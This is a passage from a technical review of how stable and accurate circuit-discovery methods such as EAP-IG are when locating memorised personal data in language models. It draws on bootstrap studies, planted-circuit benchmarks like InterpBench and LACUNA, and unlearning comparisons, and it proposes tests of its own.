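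Many surnames are rare words, so the rare-word head would probably respond to an unfamiliar surname as well as a memorised one. A high EAP-IG score for such a head on the court records could therefore reflect the rarity of the names rather than any memorised information about the people.

Repetition is another difference. One paragraph in the collection Stoehr and colleagues used occurs 40,382 times in the training text, whereas a private person's address may occur once. Eichin and colleagues found that later training tends to overwrite passages with more than five copies, especially in the lower layers, so the model needs to keep seeing them to retain them. The few passages it memorised from five or fewer copies were less prone to overwriting. Dentan and colleagues, by contrast, found no separate attention pattern for passages with few copies, and suspect that the model guessed many of them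 or that they have near-duplicates elsewhere.

How often a personal detail appears in the training data may be a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model memorises it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in whether a model memorised and revealed a detail. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. The most frequent names in the court records are therefore not necessarily the memorised ones.

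Kinds of personal data differ more in how easily a model can guess them than long passages do. A model can often guess a nationality from a name, or an email address from a name and an employer, so the lower-layer patterns for guessed text may be the better comparison for these. The last digits of a phone number are more like the random sequences of Nguyen and colleagues, so the evidence for MLP storage applies best to numbers of this kind. The court-record study searched for circuits only for names, locations and "race", all of which a model can sometimes guess.

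## How much a circuit changes with the data and the settings

Hughes and colleagues scored the edges for each type of personal data on one set of 1,000 prompt pairs, then measured the overlap between types using one circuit per type. Other passages or settings would have given somewhat different circuits. If two circuits for names can differ as much as a circuit for names and one for locations, low overlap between names and locations is not evidence of separate pathways.

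### Variation between prompts

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. A researcher wants to estimate an edge's average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, but has only a sample of them. To see how much the effect varies, the team patched the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

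They conclude that a stable circuit is hard to identify from a limited sample. But variation between prompts matters less when a researcher averages over many of them. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 3% of the mean (1/√1,000). An edge with one of the highest scores will stay near the top in almost any sample.

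The instability arises at the cut-off, where many edges have nearly the same score. Suppose edges near the cut-off score about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.0003, and neighbours in the ranking differ by 0.00001. A typical error then moves an edge about 30 places, enough to move it into or out of the circuit. Jaccard overlap gives these borderline edges the same weight as the most important ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

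### Bootstrap resampling

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data when a researcher has only one dataset. A program draws a prompt at random from a set of 1,000, puts it back, and repeats this 1,000 times. Some prompts appear several times in the new sample, and about 37% do not appear. The program repeats the whole analysis on many such samples, and the spread of the results approximates the spread between new datasets.

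Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples and found a circuit for each. They also tried new datasets from the same prompt generator, and paraphrased prompts. These are the averages over the models and tasks they tested:

| Source of variation | Mean Jaccard overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
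| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 between circuits of equal size means they share 72% of their edges. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the court-record study, than in GPT-2 small.

The gap between the first two rows is odd, because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, but that does not explain why new samples from the same generator give more stable circuits than resamples of old ones. A difference in dataset size could explain the gap, in which case 0.56 may overstate the instability. The paraphrase figure covers fewer tasks than the other two because it leaves out subject-verb agreement.

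They recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that level, two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges. Large circuits reach a fixed threshold more easily, though, because they overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain half of a network's edges have an overlap of about 0.33, compared with 0.03 for sets that each contain 5%.

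### Changing the settings

In the same paper, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and the average of the clean and corrupted gradients. They measured how much each resulting circuit overlapped with a median circuit for the task, and some overlaps were below 0.1.

These circuits are tiny. On the indirect-object task, the clean-corrupted average gave nine edges, and its overlap of 0.07 corresponds to one edge shared with a median circuit of six edges. On Greater-Than, the lowest overlap was 0.09, which corresponds to three edges shared between circuits of 10 and 28. On subject-verb agreement, all the overlaps were above 0.5. The indirect-object circuits also matched the full model poorly, each disagreeing with it on at least 69% of the prompts. The results show that the settings can determine which few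 edges rank highest, but these results are a poor guide to circuits with hundreds of edges.

The circuit also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of GPT-2 small's prompts and found different circuits with different amounts of noise. In the court records, the prompt is corrupted by replacing a name, so replacing a Turkish name with another Turkish name might select different edges from replacing it with an American one.

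### CEAP, a steadier score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, which gives every step between the corrupted and the clean input the same weight. But an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, and adds up the products:

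score = Σ_k (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

Suppose two edges, A and B, contribute separately to the metric, and the activation on each rises from 0 to 4 in two steps:

| Edge | Change in activation per step | Gradient per step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, then 1 | 0.1, then 0.9 | 1.2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2, then 2 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.6 |

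EAP-IG can rank one edge above another even when patching the second has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when the edges' contributions simply add up, the exact form of the CEAP score always ranks them correctly, while the EAP-IG score does not always do so. In a real transformer, later nodes also process the outputs of earlier ones, so the proof covers only part of what happens.

A stability comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for each of three simple tasks. Each method produced a circuit for each sample, and the overlap was calculated for each of the six pairs of circuits. The comparison was run separately for each prompt template in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful.

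This is a modest improvement, and the theorem doesn't fully explain it. A formula can rank edges wrongly in the same way for every sample, which would make the circuit inaccurate but stable. Wu and colleagues also used 200 steps for both methods, 40 times as many as the usual five, so it is unclear how much CEAP would help at the settings most studies use.

### Different wordings, different edges

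Mixed prompts are the other source of instability that Wu and colleagues identify. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which followed templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] [verb] and". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while those from different groups shared almost no edges. The indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks also produced different circuits for different templates.

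This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. However, they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Averaging over different wordings can give a stable circuit that doesn't describe how the model handles any one of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also warn against relying on such circuits to control a model. In one case, they tried to encourage plural verbs by patching a circuit found for another prompt, but the model came to favour singular verbs.

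In court records, a name may appear in the title of a case, in a list of judges or in the middle of an argument, while a location is more likely to appear in an account of events. Some of the difference between the circuits for names and locations could therefore come from the surrounding text. Intervening on edges selected from one set of passages might also do little to prevent leakage in another.

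Their work also explains why faithfulness can vary greatly between prompts. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness score differed from its ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and by about 80 with a larger one. Scores this extreme usually come from prompts where the clean and corrupted metrics are nearly equal, and don't mean that the circuit's output is far from the model's. Wu and colleagues found that on such prompts the strongest edges contribute less while the weak ones contribute about as much as before, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. If the same holds for personal data, weakly memorised details will need larger circuits than strongly memorised ones.

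### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap would matter less if the differing edges were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a task that stays the same while the vocabulary changes. The prompt lists random words and then repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of them. They built three datasets for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

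With several circuits per condition, they could compare the overlap within a band with the overlap between bands. The last row comes from a control experiment on a different task:

| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
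| Small models with two separate routes | 0.79 | 0.21 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.37, while two circuits for the same kind of word overlap by only 0.39. The difference is statistically clear in all five Pythia models, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But the effect is small, and the low overlap between rare and common words is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

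The edges that ACDC selected for only one condition also helped in the others. The researchers started from the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and measured how many more words the model copied correctly. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 in the others. The same number of random edges added one point. Replacing the model's internal state at the last position with its state from a prompt in another band worked as well as using one from the same band.

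In the control experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or give one from a table it had memorised. They kept six models in which disabling most of the attention heads impaired only the copying and disabling most of the MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. When the researchers ran each rule's circuit on the other rule, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58%. These results show that the method can detect separate mechanisms.

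The main experiment shows that overlaps as low as 0.37 are compatible with a single mechanism. The researchers deliberately chose a task that needs only one mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show that a model handles names and locations with the same one.

The findings also matter for PATCH, which disables only the edges selected for all three types of personal data. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three kept nearly all of it. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit therefore discards many useful edges. Even with three bootstrap circuits for one type of personal data, if each pair shared 72% of its edges, all three would share between 44% and 72%. PATCH might do better with edges that appear in most circuits across many resamples.

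### EAP-IG circuits at ACDC's size

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses ACDC partly because EAP-IG did badly on the copying task. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. For Pythia-1.4B, that is about 14% of the network, whereas Hughes and colleagues keep 1% or 5%.

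The way the study selected edges may be part of the problem. It describes EAP-IG as keeping the highest-scoring edges, which can leave them disconnected, and the greedy search might have done better. The test is also strict, since the right word must rank first in the whole vocabulary, and a circuit can have a high faithfulness score while ranking another word first. Even so, the result is a reason to check EAP-IG circuits directly whenever a study keeps so few edges.

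EAP-IG led to the same conclusion about word frequency as ACDC, although the Jaccard overlap between the two methods' circuit edges was only 28–60%. EAP-IG's circuits also worked about as well on other frequency bands as on their own.

### Several circuits for one task

An unstable circuit might become stable with more data or a better score. Non-identifiability is a deeper problem, because several circuits fit the model's behaviour equally well however much data a researcher has. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

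Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the same task. They trained an on-off switch for every edge of GPT-2 small so that the remaining edges could do the indirect-object task with all the others set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

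Nodes overlapped much more than edges did. The same pattern in the personal-data circuits is therefore not enough to show that different types of data have their own pathways.

Across 20 searches, the circuits for any task shared at most about 1% of their combined edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many possible explanations and that there is no essential core, but their results are consistent with a small one. Eleven edges common to the indirect-object circuits were enough for over 90% accuracy, and just three gave 86.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they prohibited those three edges, the search found circuits with more than 80% accuracy only after they split the task by the order of the names.

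The two low-overlap circuits may also depend on the edges they share. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to about 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off. If it works only then, the circuit shows what the network could do with its 1,289 edges alone, which may differ from what the intact model does.

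Chen and colleagues also offer a counting proof that such alternatives exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same output. They count each attention head and MLP layer as a single edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 10^47 possible circuits. But with 50 prompts and only ten distinguishable results for each, there are 10^50 possible outputs, which is more than the number of circuits. The proof doesn't establish that alternatives exist in that case, so the experiments are better evidence.

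In one of their simpler tests, they changed only the names in the indirect-object prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, and EAP selected different edges. This is especially relevant to personal data because changing from names to locations will probably alter the circuit too, even if the model recalls both in the same way.

### Testing whether names and locations have separate circuits

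Hughes and colleagues found edge overlaps of 23–50% between types of personal data, and the bootstrap study found an average of 56% within a task. These figures are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that each type of personal data has its own pathway, but they aren't directly comparable.

The 56% is an average over simple tasks and three models. The standard deviation of the overlaps was about 19 percentage points, so many resamples of a single task overlapped by less than 50%. The circuits also differ in size. Replacing one edge in a circuit of ten reduces the overlap from 100% to 82%, while in a circuit of 1,625 it makes almost no difference. But a large circuit includes edges from further down the ranking, where scores are closer together and edges change places more easily. The studies also used different rules for choosing edges, so it is hard to predict how stable the personal-data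 circuits are.

The direct test is to measure overlap within and between types in the same model, with the same settings:

1. Run EAP-IG on each passage for names, locations and "race", and store the edge scores for each passage separately.
2. For each type, draw 100 bootstrap samples of 1,000 passages and average the stored scores over each sample.
3. Select the same number of edges from every sample, which gives 100 circuits per type.
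4. Calculate the overlaps between circuits for the same type and between circuits for different types.

The bootstrap adds almost no computation, because EAP-IG averages over prompt pairs only at the end, so the model doesn't have to run again. For GPT-2 small, 1,000 passages produce about 32 million scores per type, which fit easily on an ordinary computer.

If two name circuits overlapped by 90%, but a name circuit and a location circuit overlapped by 39%, the method would clearly be selecting different edges for the two types. If two circuits of the same type overlapped by only 45%, most of the apparent difference between types would be noise.

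Bootstrap samples of one type all come from the same passages, which makes their circuits look more alike than circuits from new passages would. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with two separate sets of passages per type, so that the first set of names can be compared with both the second set of names and the second set of locations. The court records contain 2,089 tagged locations, just enough for two sets of 1,000 if each location has its own passage. Where possible, the passages should also have similar wording, so that the comparison isn't between case titles and accounts of events.

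A clear gap would not show whether the differing edges have different functions. Researchers could test this by disabling the edges selected only for names and measuring the leakage of both names and locations. If these edges belong to a separate pathway, name leakage should fall much more than location leakage. If both fall by about the same proportion, the edges are probably as interchangeable as those for rare and common words.

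## Tests on models where the storage place is known

A circuit could be the same in every resample and still miss the place where the model stores a name. Agreement with another method's circuit doesn't rule this out. EAP and EAP-IG both multiply an activation difference by a gradient, so they could agree on the same wrong heads. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this kind of check circular in *LACUNA*. Scoring one attribution method against another's output measures only how well the two agree.

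Circuits worked out by hand are a more independent standard, but they may also be wrong. Seth and colleagues' *CircuitKIT* tests, for example, used 15 heads from the published analysis of the indirect-object task as the right answers. EAP-IG missed six of them, and each miss could be an error in either EAP-IG or the published analysis.

The alternative is to decide in advance where a model will keep something, train it accordingly, and see whether a method finds the place.

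### Planted circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers to carry out small, known programs in chosen heads and MLP layers. During training, they replaced the values of nodes with their values on another input. The output had to change as the program's would if the node belonged to the planned circuit, and stay the same if it didn't.

They scored each method by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random item from the right set scores higher than a random item from outside it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two planted edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The planted edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

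AUC needs no threshold, but this means it can be high even when a particular threshold selects the wrong edges. Suppose 100 of 10,000 edges are planted and they rank from 501st to 600th. Each planted edge ranks above 9,400 of the 9,900 unplanted ones, so the AUC is 0.95. Yet cutting 99% of the edges leaves only the top 100, none of which are planted.

Plain EAP did poorly on the 16 models in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference in 16 models doesn't show that the two are equally good. The gradients in these models were very small, which may explain why EAP did poorly and EAP-IG didn't. Mueller and colleagues found no such advantage for EAP-IG over EAP with their planted indirect-object circuit.

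These models are tiny, and each carries out a single procedure. They test whether EAP-IG can find a computation, not whether it can find a stored address.

Planted circuits can also be used to test how reliable faithfulness scores are. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made altered versions of the planted circuit in each of ten InterpBench models, keeping the number of edges the same. They compared pairs of altered circuits to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score (based on KL divergence) also reproduced more of the full model's answers on new prompts. When they patched the excluded edges with values from other prompts, the circuit that reproduced fewer answers had the better faithfulness score in 1–16% of pairs, depending on the model. When they set those edges to zero, this happened in 8–70% of pairs.

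In one model, zeroing gave the altered circuit a better score than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method had found in ordinary language models. Even with patching, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs. Some disagreement is expected, because a small shift in probability can change the top answer. But a good faithfulness score can't replace knowing which circuit is right.

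### Sentences planted in neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted text instead of programs. They worked with MLP neurons. Each neuron has a vector in the MLP layer's second matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

Chang and colleagues' first benchmark, INJ (for injection), uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older text, so they could not already have memorised the sentences. For each sentence, the researchers chose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons' vectors at random and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested whether a localisation method could identify those neurons.

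The second benchmark, DEL (for deletion), uses passages that the models memorised in ordinary training, 105 for GPT-2 XL and 505 for each of two Pythia models. Nobody knows where these passages are stored. DEL tests whether disabling the neurons a method selects makes the model forget one passage and keep the others.

These results are for GPT-2 XL. In INJ, the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected 0.1%. In DEL, each method selected 0.5%, and the last two columns give the percentage-point drop in the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

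| Method | How it scores a neuron | INJ: planted neurons found | DEL: drop on the target passage | DEL: drop on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns which neurons to keep, with switches close to 0 or 1 | 47.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | Learns which neurons to keep, with switches of any strength | 35.4% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | Disables one neuron at a time and measures the loss | 14.3% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
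| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient as activations rise from zero to their normal values | 13.8% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | Multiplies the activation by the length of the neuron's vector | 7.5% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | – | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All five methods did far better than chance. Each selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted, so when integrated gradients found 13.8% of them, about 86% of the neurons it selected were still wrong. It did much better in the smallest GPT-2, where it found 53.5%, nearly as many as Hard Concrete.

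Integrated gradients is the closest of the five methods to EAP-IG, though it uses no corrupted prompt and scores neurons rather than edges. Approximation error does not seem to be its main weakness here, because Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect exactly and did about equally well. Chang and colleagues think the two pruning methods did best because they learn to switch off many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately. EAP-IG also scores each edge separately, so estimating each edge's effect more accurately might not help it much either.

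The selected neurons affected more than one passage. When Chang and colleagues disabled the neurons for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL, the model also became much worse at reciting other addresses. DEL cannot show whether the method failed to separate the addresses or the model stores them in shared neurons. Memorised passages also seemed to be spread over many layers, since disabling a given number of neurons across the network usually erased more of a passage than disabling the same number in one layer.

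Neither benchmark includes attention heads. Chang and colleagues also point out that training a set of weights doesn't guarantee that every one will store part of the sentence.

### LACUNA: personal data planted in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues brought this approach to personal data. Their test bed, LACUNA, consists of two open OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, that memorised the details of invented people in known weights:

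1. Take 1,200 synthetic profiles, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and divide them into six groups.
2. Give each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. The embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers of the network are not eligible.
3. Continue training the model on a mixture of general text, texts about the people, and questions and answers about them. A text about someone in group 3 changes only group 3's weights, while general text can change any weight.
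4. Train the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 of the profiles, and keep those of the other 1,050 whose details the model can reproduce.

The researchers also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but neither model memorised the details reliably. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than when training could change every weight.

LACUNA's purpose is to test unlearning methods. Three of the groups hold the details to forget, and the other three hold details of a different type that the model should keep. An AUC then measures whether an unlearning method changed the weights that hold the details to forget more than it changed other weights. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of measuring the change and reported the most favourable for each method. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

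| Method | Tokens still correct: details to forget | Tokens still correct: details to keep | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO retrains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. It suppressed most of the email addresses, but it changed the right weights barely more than the others (AUC 0.515). This is direct evidence that a large drop in leakage can come from changes in the wrong place. AlphaEdit changes a few preselected MLP layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. Neither targeted the right weights better than chance, even when the researchers looked only at the parts each method could edit.

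OracleGrad receives the correct list of weights and can change only those, so its high AUC is expected. It shows what happens when the location is right. It uses a simple algorithm that raises the loss on the details to forget and lowers it on those to keep, yet it gave the best results in the table.

To test whether the addresses were really gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each model on other people's details, then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten one. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Changing the right weights seems to help, but it isn't always necessary. OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different algorithms, so a cleaner comparison would run OracleGrad's algorithm on the same number of randomly chosen weights.

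### Planted and natural storage

A model forced to store an address in particular weights may store it differently from one that can use any weights. LACUNA's training mixture is also unusual, since 3.4 billion of its 7.7 billion tokens are about the profiles. If all of that text concerns the 1,200 chosen people, there are nearly three million tokens per person, whereas a real person's address may appear only once.

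Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that how well memorised text can be removed also depends on the kind of text. They trained a model on short stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Disabling the neurons that integrated gradients selected removed the random strings very effectively, but worked less well on the natural stories. They suggest that the model memorises natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general, and they prove that, in a simplified network, training favours this overlap. By that reasoning, a phone number should be easier to isolate than a nationality in a sentence of legal prose.

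They also tried to force a separation by letting repeated texts change only some MLP neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other texts change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and disabling the memorisation neurons still damaged its general performance because the other neurons had adapted to them. LACUNA's rule is milder because general text can change every weight, and the models' general abilities barely suffered. But if similar adaptation occurred, recalling a planted address could depend on weights outside the planted set.

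Ghosal and colleagues' own method, MemSinks, avoids a strict division. It keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and reserves the other 30% as memorisation sinks, with each text activating its own fixed selection of sinks. What the shared neurons memorise about a particular text tends to fade as the model trains on other texts. The sinks are active less often, so memorised content builds up there, and the researchers can disable the sinks after training.

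In the story experiment, disabling the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, it closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method is promising for limiting memorisation, but it would be an imperfect ground truth for a localisation test because some of the memorised text stays in the shared neurons.

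### Why LACUNA cannot test a ranking of heads

Boglioni and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, and their released models could not be used to test whether it finds the right heads. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every eligible head contains almost the same share and there are no right heads to find. A head with a million weights would have about 50,000 in each group's set, give or take roughly 200.

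The models would still allow a check on whether EAP-IG scores reflect storage. The last two layers hold none of the planted details, because training on texts about the 1,050 target profiles never changed their weights. If EAP-IG gave high scores to heads in those layers when the model recalled an address, the scores would have to reflect something other than storage, such as moving the answer to the output.

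A proper test of heads also looks feasible. In preliminary work, Boglioni and colleagues built sets from whole attention heads and whole MLP neurons, again using 5% of the weights, and the models memorised the profiles about as well as with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights for the final version because that approach works with any architecture. But the trial sets always mixed heads and neurons, so it is still unknown whether heads alone could hold the details.

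### A fair test for EAP-IG

There seems to be no published test of EAP-IG on personal data planted in known heads. InterpBench comes closest, but it plants procedures rather than personal data. A suitable test would use many copies of one model and plant the same profiles in different places. GPT-2 small is convenient because 24 of its heads have as many weights as one MLP layer. The 24 heads or the MLP layer would each make up about 5.6% of the weights in the model's layers, slightly more than LACUNA's models needed.

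1. Invent a few hundred people with details that a model can't guess, such as random licence numbers.
2. Train the copies on these profiles. In a third of them, allow only 24 randomly chosen heads to change, and in another third only one randomly chosen MLP layer. In the rest, allow every weight to change.
3. Use only details that all the copies reproduce with similar confidence, so that differences in the scores do not simply reflect how well each copy memorised them.
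4. Run EAP-IG on pairs of prompts that differ in the person's name and end just before the detail, so that the model has to recall it.
5. Rank the heads and MLP layers in each copy, and subtract the scores they had before the training.

In the first two groups, all other weights stay frozen, so the new details can only be in the chosen weights. Restoring the chosen heads to their original weights one at a time would show which ones matter. The randomly chosen heads also need to differ from copy to copy, because a head's layer affects how many edges it has and therefore how high it can score.

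An AUC for the 24 chosen heads would be a useful first measure, but EAP-IG could do well on it without distinguishing storage from other effects on the output. A head that stores an address must also affect the output, so it ought to score highly. The copies with the details in an MLP layer are a harder test. Their heads store nothing new, but some must still carry the person's name to the end of the prompt. If those heads score as highly as the chosen heads do in the first group, a high score is not a sign of storage.

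A blind trial would measure this directly by asking someone who sees only the rankings whether each copy stores the details in heads or in an MLP layer. Guessing would be right half the time. To keep the task fair, the person should learn the difference from one set of copies and be tested on another.

The unrestricted copies are the most like the models trained on court records, but where they store the details is unknown. Researchers could see which of the other two groups their rankings resemble, then check the result by restoring the original weights of all the heads, or of all the MLP layers, and counting how many details the model can still reproduce. This check is imperfect because restoring the heads could also break a retrieval path that training had changed. Moving only the trained heads or only the trained MLP layers into the original model would help, because any detail the model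 could then reproduce must be stored at least partly in the moved weights.
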